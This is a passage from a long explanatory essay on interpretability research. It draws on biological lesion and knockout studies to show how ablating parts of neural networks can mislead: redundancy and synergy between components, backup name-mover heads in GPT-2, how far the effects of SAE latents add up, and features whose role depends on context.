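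A processor's transistors form simple circuits, such as adders, that any program can use. Suppose one program adds 1 and 2, which in binary is 01 + 10 = 11, and another adds 1 and 3, which is 01 + 11 = 100. Only the second sum involves carrying a digit. If someone removes a transistor that handles carrying, the second program fails and the first still works. This shows that the second program needs the transistor but reveals very little about what the transistor does.

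Other methods gave similarly poor guidance. Some transistors responded strongly to the brightness of the last pixel displayed, although they had no direct role in setting it. Most pairs of transistors were almost uncorrelated, but treating the transistors as independent gave very bad predictions for larger groups.

Methods that start from the chip's overall activity did little better than methods that start from its parts. Jonas and Kording averaged activity over regions of the chip and found rhythms much like those of a brain, but the rhythms revealed little about the computation. They also compressed the activity of all the transistors into six underlying signals. Some of these matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. Both are real and important, but knowing about them doesn't explain how the chip runs a program.

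Jonas and Kording accept that people should be cautious about generalising from a microprocessor to a brain, since brains evolved, are noisy and do far more in parallel. But they point out that many of the differences should make the chip easier to understand. It has a single type of transistor, behaves the same way every time and is tiny by comparison.

A better objection is that the experiments applied each method more or less mechanically to three start-up sequences, whereas a good experimenter forms a hypothesis and designs a task to test it. Jonas and Kording largely accept this. They call their use of the methods naive, and say that removing transistors could have been more informative if the chip had been performing the same mathematical operation at every step. The network that Nanda and colleagues explained fits this description well, since it did only modular addition. A language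 model answering a question is more like the chip starting a game, because many operations happen together.

### Silencing part of a songbird's brain

On the chip, the experimenters removed exactly what they meant to remove but misread the result. In a living brain, removing one part can also temporarily stop other parts from performing their own functions. Otchy, Wolff and colleagues demonstrated this in zebra finches in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (2015). They studied Nif, a small brain region that sends signals to HVC, a region thought to control the timing of the bird's learned song.

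The researchers silenced Nif in five birds by injecting a drug. The birds typically sang within 20 minutes, but their songs resembled the babbling of young birds. The same dose injected slightly above Nif had no effect, so the change in song was probably not caused by the drug leaking into HVC. In five birds, the researchers destroyed Nif. These birds began singing again two days later, and their songs were close to normal even though they had not practised in the meantime.

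The first result suggests that Nif helps to produce the song, but the second suggests otherwise. To find out what happened in between, Otchy and colleagues destroyed Nif on one side of the brain while recording from HVC. Activity in HVC fell immediately and then recovered, and by the second day the song had reliably returned to its old form. The best explanation seems to be that HVC neurons normally receive background input from Nif and adjust when it disappears.

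Suppose an HVC neuron fires when its input reaches 1, and it receives 0.8 from other HVC neurons and 0.4 from Nif. Without Nif, its input is only 0.8 and it stays silent. If its threshold then drops to 0.7, it fires again, and at the right moment, because its timing comes from the other HVC neurons. A computer model with this kind of adjustment reproduced the birds' recovery, though Otchy and colleagues could not rule out other mechanisms.

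A brain region is called "permissive" for a behaviour if the behaviour needs the region's activity in the short term but gets no essential information from it. A region that supplies essential information or computation is "instructive". Nif appears to be permissive for a song the bird already knows. The motor cortex showed the same pattern in rats that had learned to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. The skill survived permanent removal of the motor cortex, although sudden silencing of the same region ruined it.

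Hu and colleagues compare the finch experiment to ablating attention heads, where the measured effect also depends on both the head and how everything after it responds. But ablating part of a trained network resembles only the sudden silencing. Later components may partly compensate within the same run, but the weights stay fixed, so the network does not gradually retune itself as HVC did. Ablation can therefore make a permissive component look instructive. Suppose a head adds the same vector to the residual stream whatever the text. The vector carries no information about the text, yet setting the head's output to zero may still disrupt later layers, because they were trained with that vector present. Setting the output to its average instead would leave the vector in place and change nothing. A large difference between the two kinds of ablation is therefore a sign that the head may be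 permissive.

Recovery of a behavior after damage can also mislead. In *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics*, Torok, Luebbert and colleagues (2023) permanently silenced some of the inhibitory neurons in the HVC of zebra finches. Within ten days the birds' songs no longer resembled the originals. By about day 70 they were again very similar, but nighttime activity in HVC was still well below that of untreated birds. The circuit was apparently producing the same song in a different way. Two systems can therefore behave alike and still need different explanations, even when one is a later state of the other.

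### Two halves of a mouse's brain

The finch experiments compared ways of removing one region. In *Robust neuronal dynamics in premotor cortex during motor planning*, Li, Daie and colleagues (2016) learned more about organisation by removing two regions, separately and together. While a mouse waits to make a movement it has already chosen, neurons in the premotor cortex on both sides of its brain show activity that predicts the movement, and the researchers wanted to know how the brain keeps this activity going.

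When the researchers briefly silenced one side, the activity there quickly recovered, but when they silenced both sides, the information about the coming movement did not return. After they cut the main bundle of fibres between the two halves of the brain, each side could maintain the activity without the other. The table shows the results that four simple kinds of organisation would produce.

| Where the plan is kept | After silencing one side | After silencing both sides | After cutting the link |
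|---|---|---|---|
| On each side, with no exchange | Silenced side does not recover | Neither side recovers | Both keep the plan |
| On both sides, each needing the other | Neither side keeps the plan | Neither side recovers | Neither keeps the plan |
| On each side, and each can restore the other | Silenced side recovers | Neither side recovers | Both keep the plan |
| Somewhere else that can restore both | Silenced side recovers | Both sides recover | Both keep the plan |

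Only the third row matches all the results. No single intervention would have been enough to identify the organisation. A researcher who silenced one side and checked the mouse's behaviour after the activity had recovered might have concluded that neither side was needed. Silencing both sides would have shown that they matter, but three of the four kinds of organisation predict that result.

The table simplifies the biology. *Activity map of a cortico-cerebellar loop underlying motor planning* reports that this preparatory activity also depends on the thalamus and the cerebellum, so each "side" may be a loop through several regions. The experiment shows that the two sides can back each other up, but not that either does so without help from these other regions.

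Other animals have similar backups. *Methods matter*, a guide to such experiments, describes two regions of the monkey brain that can each trigger rapid eye movements. Permanently destroying either one causes only a temporary problem, but destroying both causes a lasting one. The lesson for neural networks is to ablate plausible backups together as well as one at a time.

### Where the comparison holds

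In both neural networks and organisms, gradual adjustment produces parts that nobody designed for a stated purpose. Many of these parts affect one another, and some can take over the function of others. The differences described below matter just as much for how far biology's experience applies to neural networks.

| | Organism | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | Usually a small sample of cells for a limited time | Every activation on any chosen input |
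| Repeating a test | Animals differ and change between trials | The same input and settings give the same result |
| Changing a part | The change may spread or cause other damage | A researcher can set any value exactly |
| Response to lasting damage | The body may adjust over hours or months | The weights stay fixed unless someone retrains it |
| Boundaries | Membranes enclose cells | The design separates heads and neurons, but nothing encloses a feature |

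Ayonrinde and Jaburi are right that hardly any other science has access to what it studies as good as neural network research has, though in practice that access is a little short of perfect. Companies often keep the weights of their best models private, recording everything in a large model takes a lot of computing and storage, and rounding can make two runs differ slightly.

In one respect, networks are harder to divide into parts than organisms are, because their parts lack clear boundaries. Love and Hüttemann point out in *Comparing Part-Whole Reductive Explanations in Biology and Physics* that explaining something by its parts requires a way to tell what is inside it. A cell's membrane separates inside from outside. Biologists may still choose the wrong unit, but they can see cells under a microscope before they have a theory of what cells do. Researchers have to infer a network's features,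 which Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare to subatomic particles, because physicists had to posit those particles before they could find them.

Love and Hüttemann also distinguish two ways parts can explain a whole. In physics, the energy of a gas at a given moment may simply be the sum of its molecules' energies. In biology, the parts usually cause the whole's behavior over time, as when proteins shift inside muscle cells and the muscle then contracts. A transformer fits both descriptions because its components' outputs add up and each output also depends on earlier ones.

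### What better access would and would not fix

Some of biology's difficulties clearly came from researchers' limited ability to observe and control the parts they studied. The Myf5 knockout disturbed a neighbouring gene because the tools were not precise enough. Otchy and colleagues needed extra injections to check that their drug had not spread. Neuroscientists often have to guess at connections from partial recordings, and they cannot run the same animal twice from exactly the same state. Interpretability researchers can avoid nearly all of these problems, so biology's failures of this kind are weak evidence against taking networks apart.

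Perfect access would not have removed the other difficulties. MyoD and Myf5 would still compensate for each other's loss, so an experimenter would have to think of disabling both. The effect of a coat-colour gene would still depend on a second gene. Experimenters also cannot try every combination, since 1,000 attention heads alone form about 166 million groups of three. The microprocessor is the clearest case, because Jonas and Kording had complete access to it and the standard methods still failed.

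Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare an interpretability researcher to a biologist who knows every reaction in every cell and the structure of every relevant molecule. That biologist would still have to work out which reactions belong together and which details to ignore. The main advantage of knowing this much would be correcting mistakes faster. Biologists took eleven years to correct the conclusion that mice without MyoD and Myf5 cannot form skeletal muscle. In a network, researchers can often check within minutes whether an ablation has disturbed something else, if they suspect it has and know what to measure.

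## Whether the effects of the parts add up

Mice that lack either MyoD or Myf5 form muscle fairly normally, while mice that lack both do much worse. Interpretability researchers can look for the same pattern in a network by ablating two components separately and then together. Let E(A) be the damage from ablating component A, measured as the fall in a score for how well the model does a task. Let E(A, B) be the damage from ablating A and B in the same run. The interaction effect is

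I(A, B) = E(A, B) − E(A) − E(B)

When it is zero, the effects add up, and someone who had studied each component alone could have predicted the joint result.

### Redundancy and synergy in two components

Suppose the score is 1 when a network succeeds and 0 when it fails. If either of two components is enough for success, ablating one changes nothing and ablating both lowers the score to 0. The interaction effect is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1, and the components are redundant. If the network needs both components, ablating either one lowers the score to 0, and ablating the other as well can't lower it further. The interaction effect is then 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. This is called synergy, because the components together produce something that neither produces alone.

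| Arrangement | Ablate A | Ablate B | Ablate both | Interaction effect | Restore only A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The job takes both | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Each does half | ½ | ½ | 1 | 0 | ½ |

Separate ablations mislead in the first two rows. Neither component seems to matter when the two are redundant, and each seems responsible for the whole effect when they are synergistic. The last column gives the gain from restoring A to a network that has lost both components. A component can look useless or vital depending on whether someone removes it from a working network or restores it to a broken one.

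The sign of the interaction also depends on the experiment. If a task requires both components, restoring either one alone gains nothing and restoring both gains 1, so the joint gain is larger than the sum. A report of "synergy" or a positive interaction is hard to interpret unless the reader knows whether the researchers removed or restored components.

### Where interactions arise in a transformer

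The outputs of heads and MLP layers add up in the residual stream, so interactions must arise in the later operations that take the stream as input. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that a component does not interact with the rest of the model if everything after it responds linearly over the range tested. Three operations in a transformer are nonlinear.

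The effects of separate components may not add up when they pass through attention. An attention head converts scores into weights that sum to 1. If it is choosing between two tokens and the right one scores s higher, the right token gets a weight of 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). Suppose two earlier components each add 3 to s and nothing else contributes to it. The weight is 0.998 with both components, 0.953 with one and 0.5 with neither. Removing either component alone lowers the weight by about 0.045, but removing both lowers it by 0.498, more than five times the sum of the separate effects.

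Removing an MLP neuron's inputs one at a time can have effects that add up to more than the effect of removing them together. For example, a neuron might add its inputs, subtract 1 and replace negative totals with zero. Two inputs of 1 then give an output of 1, and removing either input or both lowers the output to 0. The separate effects add up to 2, but the combined effect is 1.

The third operation is normalisation, which rescales the stream to a standard size before each component reads it. Suppose two heads each write 3 in the direction of the right answer, and the rest of the network writes 4 at right angles to it. After the stream is rescaled to a length of 1, its component in the answer's direction is 6/√52, or 0.83. Without one head it is 3/5, or 0.6, and without both it is 0. Removing either head alone therefore lowers the component by 0.23, but removing both lowers it by 0.83.

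Interactions also tend to be larger when the intervention changes the activations more. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked attention heads in two ways, by the damage from replacing a head's output in a normal run and by the gain from restoring it in an altered one. When the altered prompt differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.996 in GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. When the altered prompt used different names throughout, the correlation was 0.51 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in the larger GPT-2 medium. An experimenter who makes only small changes may therefore conclude that effects add up, even if they don't under larger changes.

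Vaidyanathan and colleagues also tested 129 small transformers that a tool called Tracr had compiled from ordinary programs, and 99 of them had essentially no interactions of this kind. Olah's comparison of a network to a compiled program works best for networks like these, which were compiled from programs. Methods that do well on them may do worse on trained networks.

### The cost of testing combinations

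GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs, 487,344 groups of three and about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets (2¹⁴⁴). In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) took 2.9 seconds to ablate all 144 heads, one at a time, on 48 prompts. At that speed, testing every pair would take three and a half minutes and every group of three under three hours, but testing every subset would take about 10³⁴ years. For Llama 3.1 8B, which has 1,024 heads, testing every pair would take about a day.

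Testing every pair may not be enough. Suppose any one of three components can do a job. Ablating one does nothing, ablating two does nothing, and ablating all three causes complete failure. Every pairwise interaction is zero. The three-way interaction is whatever the single and pairwise effects leave unexplained:

I(A, B, C) = E(A, B, C) − E(A, B) − E(A, C) − E(B, C) + E(A) + E(B) + E(C)

In this example it equals 1. Vaidyanathan and colleagues' theorem extends the formula to any set of components. The damage from ablating the set equals the sum of the separate effects plus one interaction term for every subset of two or more. For three components,

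E(A, B, C) = E(A) + E(B) + E(C) + I(A, B) + I(A, C) + I(B, C) + I(A, B, C)

A set of n components has 2ⁿ − n − 1 interaction terms, so 11 heads have 2,036. The theorem is exact because it is bookkeeping, and it doesn't establish whether the terms are large. It matters in practice because researchers often test a circuit by ablating everything outside it. The result includes the interactions among all the ablated components, which measuring components one at a time doesn't reveal.

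### The indirect-object circuit

The best-known example of redundancy in a language model comes from a circuit that Kevin Wang and colleagues described in 2023. GPT-2 small usually completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The standard measure is the model's output score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". Some early heads detect that "John" occurs twice. Later heads, called S-inhibition heads, direct attention away from the repeated name, and three name-mover heads then copy the remaining name to the output. Two "negative" name movers shift the output toward the wrong name.

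When Wang and colleagues ablated the three name movers, the model still did the task quite well because other heads compensated. They labelled eight of these heads backup name movers, which brought the circuit to 26 heads. They found the backups only by ablating groups of heads. Thomas McGrath and colleagues reported similar compensation in 2023 and called it the Hydra effect. In 2024, Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda linked this self-repair partly to normalisation and partly to "anti-erasure". In anti-erasure, later components that usually cancel some of a head's output have less to cancel once the head is removed.

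Gong and colleagues measured how much the combined effect of the name movers and their backups differs from the sum of their separate effects. The intact model's score was 2.57.

| Ablated heads | Sum of separate effects | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing all 11 heads does almost twice as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. For a random set of 11 heads, the damage nearly equals the sum, so the extra damage does not come simply from breaking many heads at once. The effects also roughly add up within each group, which means the redundancy is between the groups. A researcher who tested only one group would have concluded that its heads mattered little.

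The word "backup" only partly describes how the model recovers when heads are removed. Gong and colleagues measured how much each group of heads writes directly toward the right name. When they removed the name movers, which had contributed 2.52, the backups' contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. The contribution of the other 133 heads, which on balance had favoured the wrong name, rose from −0.77 to 0.39. This second increase is slightly larger, so about half of the recovery comes from heads outside the documented backups.

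Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced heads' outputs with outputs from prompts containing other names, whereas Gong and colleagues set them to zero, so the two studies' numbers are not directly comparable. Of the four backups that most resemble name movers, three had about the same effect whether or not the name movers were ablated. The largest change came from a head that normally lowers the score. Ablating it raised the score by 0.36 in the intact model but lowered it by 0.24 once the name movers were ablated. This head accounts for more than half of the total interaction between the individual backups and the name-mover group.

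The circuit also contains real examples of the arrangements in the first two rows of the table. In the same experiments, replacing the output of one name mover lowered the score by only 0.29, but restoring it alone in the altered run raised the score by 2.58. For one induction head, replacing the output lowered the score by 1.08, but restoring it alone raised the score by only 0.02, because its output is useful only when later heads can act on it. How important either head is depends on the rest of the network.

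### Finding a backup that looks idle

A simple formula shows why tests on the intact network can miss a backup. Let p be 1 when the primary component is working and 0 when it is not, let b be the same for the backup, and let the score be

y = p + (1 − p)b

When p is 1, the score is 1 whatever b is, so ablating the backup or changing it slightly has no effect. The same is true of a third component that does not appear in the formula. The score depends on b only when p is 0. Gong and colleagues use such an example to prove that no measure computed from a single component's behaviour in the intact network can always tell a backup from an irrelevant component.

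They solve this by ablating the primary components first, measuring every other head's effect again, and ranking the heads by how much their effects have grown. The growth in a head's effect reflects all its interactions with the removed group, of every order, so no one has to measure them individually. For the indirect-object circuit, this takes 283 model evaluations, compared with 567 for an approach that considers only pairs.

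The ranking by growth placed a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time. The best standard attribution method applied to the intact model did so 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Ranking heads by how closely their activity in the intact model rises and falls with that of the name movers did almost as well as ranking by growth, at 93%. The proof about single components doesn't cover this measurement, which compares heads with one another. But removing its top eight heads along with the name movers matched the effect of removing the documented backups less closely than removing the top heads by growth did. Even so, only four of the top eight heads by growth were documented backups. To check that the method wasn't just detecting damage in general, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random trios of heads for those whose removal disturbed the model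 as much as removing the name movers did. When they removed these trios instead, the method ranked the backups no better than chance.

They also kept the normalisation factors fixed at their usual values. This improved the ranking to 98%, so rescaling does not explain the backups' growth. They then removed the name movers while holding the backups at their normal outputs, which lowered the score by a further 0.57. This is good evidence that the backups' response helps to preserve the behaviour.

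To use the method, a researcher must already know the primary components, and only this one circuit has documented backups to check the results against. For other kinds of heads, Gong and colleagues compared the growth in each head's effect with a separate measure of how much repair it did. The correlation was positive in 11 of 12 tests but averaged only 0.12. This suggests the method detects something real outside the original circuit, but not that it can reliably identify individual backups there.

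### Chains, overlaps and reversals

The sign of an interaction can help show how components are organised. Vaidyanathan and colleagues studied GPT-2 small on prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the ending should be above 32. They measured performance as the average output score for endings above the starting year minus the average for the rest. In 2023, Michael Hanna and colleagues had described the early MLP layers as a chain in which each layer mostly relies on those before it.

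In a chain, ablating two links should do less damage than the separate effects predict, because the later link can do little without the earlier one's output. This happened when the first layer, MLP0, was ablated together with each of the next three. But ablating MLP1 lowered the score by 0.374, ablating MLP2 lowered it by 0.517, and ablating both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the separate effects. This interaction effect suggests that the two layers overlap in function, which Hanna and colleagues could not have seen because they did not ablate combinations. The separate effects still predict about four fifths of the joint damage, so their sum is a reasonable first estimate.

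Adding the effect of ablating the indirect-object circuit to the effect of ablating the heads outside it greatly overstates their combined effect. Ablating all 26 heads in the circuit lowers the score by 4.75, while ablating all 144 heads in the model lowers it by only 3.68. The heads outside the circuit raise the score by 1.44 when the circuit is working. When the circuit is ablated, they push the model toward the wrong name, and ablating them too raises the score by about 1.1. The interaction effect is −2.52, which is larger in magnitude than the outside heads' own contribution.

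This matters for anyone who hopes to treat a circuit as one of Simon's rooms, because grouping the heads into a circuit hides the interactions among them but leaves a strong one between the circuit and the other heads. However, ablating 26 or 144 heads at once puts the model in a state far from any that occurs in normal use. Interactions measured in that state may overstate how much the circuit and the other heads depend on each other when the model is intact.

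### What three-way ablations showed in a cell model

In *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, Kendiukhov (2026) tested groups of three SAE latents, as well as pairs, in Geneformer. This transformer treats genes as a language model treats words and was trained on the gene activity of about 100 million single cells. Each of the eight groups had one latent from each of layers 0, 5 and 11. In seven of the groups, all three latents had labels from the same biological process, such as cell division. Kendiukhov ablated the latents singly, in pairs and all together in 200 cells, and measured the effects on latents in layer 17.

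Of 5,000 measured effects, 94.1% were subadditive, meaning the joint effect was smaller than the sum of the separate effects. Only 0.14% were superadditive, and the rest were roughly additive. Kendiukhov concludes that the model is massively redundant and has no synergy.

The measurements are informative, but the wording of this interpretation is easy to misread. If the latents were backups for one another, ablating one would do little and ablating all three would do a lot, which is a superadditive result. We would expect a subadditive result if the job takes all three. A subadditive result could also come from a chain running from layer 0 to layer 11, or from a floor, since a downstream latent that has already fallen to zero can't fall further. The experiment therefore found very few hidden backups among these latents. It does not rule out mechanisms that need several latents at once, because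 those would be among the subadditive 94.1%.

Kendiukhov also reports that redundancy increases as more latents are involved. The joint effect averaged 0.74 of the sum of the separate effects for pairs and 0.59 for groups of three. But redundancy within pairs would by itself lower the ratio for groups of three. If every pair has a ratio of 0.74 and there is no three-way interaction, the ratio for three latents should be 2 × 0.74 − 1, or 0.48, because each latent belongs to two pairs. The measured 0.59 is closer to additive than that. The one group that mixed two biological processes had a ratio of 0.56, so sharing a process doesn't seem to explain the pattern.

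Eight groups are a small sample. Kendiukhov also measured each effect as a difference in averages divided by the spread of the values. If an ablation changes the spread, the measured effects may not add up even when the underlying changes do.

### How nearly SAE latents add up

Attention heads are only one way to divide a network, and another division might produce fewer interactions. Ma, Mei and Sala tested this with SAE latents in three language models of 4 to 8 billion parameters (*Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, 2026). For each prompt, they took the 16 most active latents at one layer and one token. They kept some, removed the others, left the rest of the activation vector unchanged and recorded the model's behaviour. Sixteen latents have 65,536 subsets, of which they sampled 384. They fitted a prediction to 256 of these and tested it on the other 128.

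The simplest prediction gives each latent a fixed effect θᵢ and adds up the effects of those in the subset S:

ĝ(S) = θ₀ + Σ θᵢ

A pairwise prediction adds one more number for each of the 120 pairs. The additivity residual is the share of the variation in behaviour that a prediction leaves unexplained:

residual = average of (g(S) − ĝ(S))² / variance of g(S)

where g(S) is the behaviour that the model actually showed. A residual of 0 means that the effects add up perfectly.

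The researchers tested six behaviours in each model, including copying, matching verbs to subjects and the indirect-object task, which gave 18 settings. Many of the residuals were small. For example, when Mistral 7B matched verbs to subjects, the typical residual was about 0.02, so a simple sum explained 98% of the variation.

To test whether the choice of latents was responsible for this, Ma and colleagues used a random rotation to mix the 16 contributions into 16 new ones. The new contributions had the same total and spanned the same directions, and the later layers were unchanged, so only the choice of pieces differed. The original latents had lower residuals than the rotated ones in all 18 settings. In the Mistral example, the rotated pieces had a residual of about 0.12. This is good evidence that sparse autoencoders find pieces better suited to separate study than arbitrary directions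 are.

Including pairs improved the predictions in every setting, raising the correlation between the predicted and actual rankings of unseen subsets from 0.978 to 0.996 on average. Replacing the pairs with the same number of randomly chosen three-way terms worked less well, so the improvement did not come just from having more numbers to fit.

A low residual does not quite mean that single ablations predict joint ones. If either of two latents is enough to produce a behaviour, the behaviour is 0 when both are ablated and 1 in the other three cases. The best additive fit gives each latent an effect of ½, although ablating either one from the intact model has no effect. The residual is one third, so a simple sum explains two thirds of the variation even when the latents are completely redundant. A residual of 0.02 is still very low by comparison. But the fitted effects are averages over many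 partly ablated versions of the model, and a researcher who ablates each latent once does not get those averages.

The design also leaves out some of the cases where interactions are most likely. Choosing the most active latents excludes any backup that stays inactive until another part fails. All 16 latents belong to the same layer, so the test doesn't cover combinations of latents from different layers, like those in the cell model. Residuals usually fell when the researchers chose a later layer, and they also fell for the rotated pieces, partly because less computation remained that could make the response nonlinear.

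Adding latents from outside gave a very different result. Ma and colleagues combined 16 published steering directions in Llama 3.1 8B and measured how the model's answers to 1,400 exam-style questions changed. Summing the directions' separate effects left 64% of the variation unexplained. The pairwise prediction still left 39% unexplained, though it raised the correlation between predicted and actual rankings from 0.59 to 0.78. Someone who tests steering directions one at a time therefore can't reliably predict what several will do together.

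Interactions also matter more when an explanation has to be very small. Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026), in *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)*, selected features from cross-layer transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but have features that write to several later layers. Their method raises the score of a borderline feature if it and the features already chosen together recover more of the model's behaviour than would be expected from what each recovers separately. On the indirect-object task, 50 features chosen this way reproduced the model's outputs about as well as 75 chosen by their separate scores. With 200 features the advantage almost disappeared, probably because a larger set includes most of the useful combinations anyway.

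### Interactions depend on the choice of variables

The comparison with rotated latents is one example of how the choice of variables can affect whether the effects of the parts add up. *Higher-Order Interactions in Complex Systems* (Pérez-Reche, 2026) reviews research on systems in which three or more elements seem to interact in a way that no sum of pairwise effects can reproduce. Whether a system has such interactions depends on which variables describe it, which states it can be in and what law governs it. The same system may have them in one set of variables but not in another.

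If y = ab, the effect of changing a depends on b, but log y = log a + log b, so the effects add up on a logarithmic scale. The network that multiplies modulo 113 looked unreadable for much the same reason, until researchers described it in terms of exponents. Whether two effects count as interacting also depends on the choice of score. When yeast geneticists assume that independent effects multiply, they expect two mutations that separately slow growth to 90% and 80% of normal to slow it to 72% together. A researcher who assumed that the losses add up would expect 70% and would count 72% as an interaction.

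Restricting the possible states can also remove an interaction. In one of Pérez-Reche's examples, three variables can each be 1 or −1, and the law contains their product, which is a three-way term. If the three must always add up to 1, exactly one of them is −1, so the product is always −1 and the term is just a constant. Features in superposition may be similar, because an interaction between two features that never occur together has no effect in normal use. Ablation can create states that normal inputs never produce, and so reveal interactions that the working network doesn't rely on.

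If several elements are each linked only to a shared intermediary, leaving the intermediary out of the description can make them appear to interact as a group. A researcher who lists attention heads but ignores the MLP layers between them may therefore find group interactions that would break down into simpler ones if the MLP layers were included.

But relabelling variables can hide an interaction without removing it. The redundant pair has the score y = a + b − ab. Defining c = ab turns this into a plain sum, y = a + b − c, but the interaction remains in c, which depends on a and b together. A change of variables helps when the new variables are simpler to explain or also useful for other tasks, as exponents are for multiplication.

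Pérez-Reche proposes that before researchers call a system reducible, they settle which simpler models are allowed, what those models must reproduce, and how accurately. Claims about additivity in networks often leave one of these out. Ma and colleagues found that sums over active SAE latents at one layer reproduce a single behavioural score, often to within a few per cent of its variation, but this does not show that the network's mechanism is a sum.

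### What this gives each position

The results support studying the parts separately more than critics of that approach would expect. Good units reduce interactions, the effects of random groups of heads are nearly additive, and measuring groups of heads instead of single heads was enough to expose the backups. But the results also rule out the most convenient version of the method, which is to rank components by their separate effects and keep the top ones, because it undervalues both the name movers and their backups.

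Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument depends on many weak interactions adding up to a large effect, but the clearest failure of additivity in these studies is concentrated in a few identifiable heads. Their argument is stronger for combined steering, where pairs leave 39% of the variation unexplained, and for the interaction between the indirect-object circuit and the rest of the model. In both cases, measuring the joint result directly is safer than calculating it from the parts, but neither shows that a description of the whole would be simple.

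The combined view fits the SAE results best, since adding up the separate effects gives a good first estimate and including the effects of pairs corrects much of the remaining error. It fits the indirect-object circuit less well. Interactions there can reverse a component's effect, and researchers knew which groups to ablate only because they already had a theory of what the heads were doing. The model containing that circuit also has only 124 million parameters, and finding the right groups will probably be much harder in a model thousands of times larger.

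## Whether a part keeps its role when the context changes

Biochemists often study a pathway, a chain of reactions that turns one substance into another, by measuring each reaction separately and combining the results. White (2016), in *Decomposing complexity*, examined when this is justified. White thinks Bechtel and Richardson overstated the danger that feedback and nonlinear responses pose to this method, and that it matters more whether a part follows the same causal laws inside the pathway as outside it. White calls this condition causal law modularity.

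A simple pathway shows why feedback alone does little harm. Suppose one enzyme makes a substance at a rate of 10 − p, where p is the amount already present, and another enzyme removes it at a rate of p. The amount settles where

10 − p = p

so p = 5. The substance slows its own production, and the enzymes interact too strongly to count as nearly decomposable in Simon's sense. Yet anyone who had measured both rates in a test tube could have predicted the result. Now suppose that another molecule in the cell binds to the second enzyme and triples its rate. The amount settles at 2.5, and the test-tube measurements give the wrong answer because one of the laws has changed.

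White argues that the laws in real pathways depend heavily on context, so decomposition may often be unwarranted. *How is scientific analysis possible?* also holds that something about a part must carry over from isolation to the whole. It rules out behaviour and laws, and proposes causal influence instead. For example, gravity pulls on a feather equally in air and in a vacuum, even though the feather falls much more slowly in air.

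### What has to stay the same in a network

The rule that maps a neuron's inputs to its output trivially meets White's condition, because the neuron's weights are fixed and the same input gives the same output whatever text the model is reading. But researchers usually want to make a more useful claim, such as that an attention head makes the verb agree with its subject. Whether that claim holds depends on the inputs the head normally receives and on what later components do with its output, and both can change with the text.

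Suppose a component writes an amount a into the residual stream, and the output weights directly add 2a to the score for the word "are". If we ignore normalisation, raising a by 1 always adds 2 to that score, so a description of this effect based on one set of prompts will hold for any other.

Suppose a later MLP layer multiplies a by another quantity, g, as the MLP layers of many current models can. If g is 1 in English text and −1 in French text, raising a raises the score in English and lowers it in French. A researcher who used only English prompts would predict every English result correctly, but their general description of what a does would be wrong.

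### One neuron with several meanings

An early example of this problem appears in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, in which Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) collected the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in the last layer of the language model BERT. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from a set of Wikipedia passages described historical events with dates, and those from novels described people taking things out of pockets and bags.

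Annotators found a common pattern in the top ten sentences for 20 of 25 neurons, but in only 4 of 29 randomly chosen sets of sentences. They also found one for 27 of 33 random directions, so a convincing set of examples is poor evidence that a neuron is a meaningful unit. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four datasets.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion largely to how sentences are arranged in BERT's activation space. Similar sentences lie close together, and each dataset occupies its own region. The ten sentences furthest along almost any direction therefore tend to be close together and alike, but another dataset will have different sentences there. Neuron 221 followed the same rule in every dataset, but the researchers saw a different subset of its inputs each time.

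One response is to use more varied text, and another is to choose neurons whose effect is easier to identify. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) studied neurons that promote a specific next token, and argued that these are more likely to behave consistently across contexts. This seems plausible, but the approach describes a neuron by its effect, which cannot be determined from the sentences that activate it.

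### What activates a feature and what the feature does

If a later component reads the residual stream along a direction w, latent i of a sparse autoencoder contributes

fᵢ (w · dᵢ)

where fᵢ is the latent's activation and dᵢ is its decoder column. Two latents might both have an activation of 3 on the same text, but if w · d is 2 for one and 0 for the other, they contribute 6 and 0. Their top activating examples could be identical, because these depend only on fᵢ.

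In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) gave sparse autoencoder latents in two Gemma 2 models two scores. The input score measures how well the tokens that activate a latent match the tokens its direction promotes, and the output score measures how much boosting the latent actually promotes those tokens. Latents rarely scored high on both. One latent was active on the word "primary", but boosting it strongly made the model write "school" over and over, as if it were completing the phrase "primary school".

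Selecting latents by their output scores raised the steering score on the AxBench benchmark from 0.293 to 0.546 at one layer and from 0.387 to 0.470 at another. Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement, but they compare their results with the benchmark's original ones, so that figure includes gains from other differences in method. Prompting alone scored about 1.07.

In May 2026, researchers at Anthropic found a clear example of a feature whose effect depended on the context. When they asked a model for the colour of grass, two features with similar green-related examples were active on the same token. Suppressing the first changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the second changed nothing. The second feature had strong connections to later features for writing colours as hex codes, the six-character codes used on web pages, so the researchers asked for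 the hex value of green. This time, suppressing the second feature changed the answer from 00FF00 (green) to 0000FF (blue).

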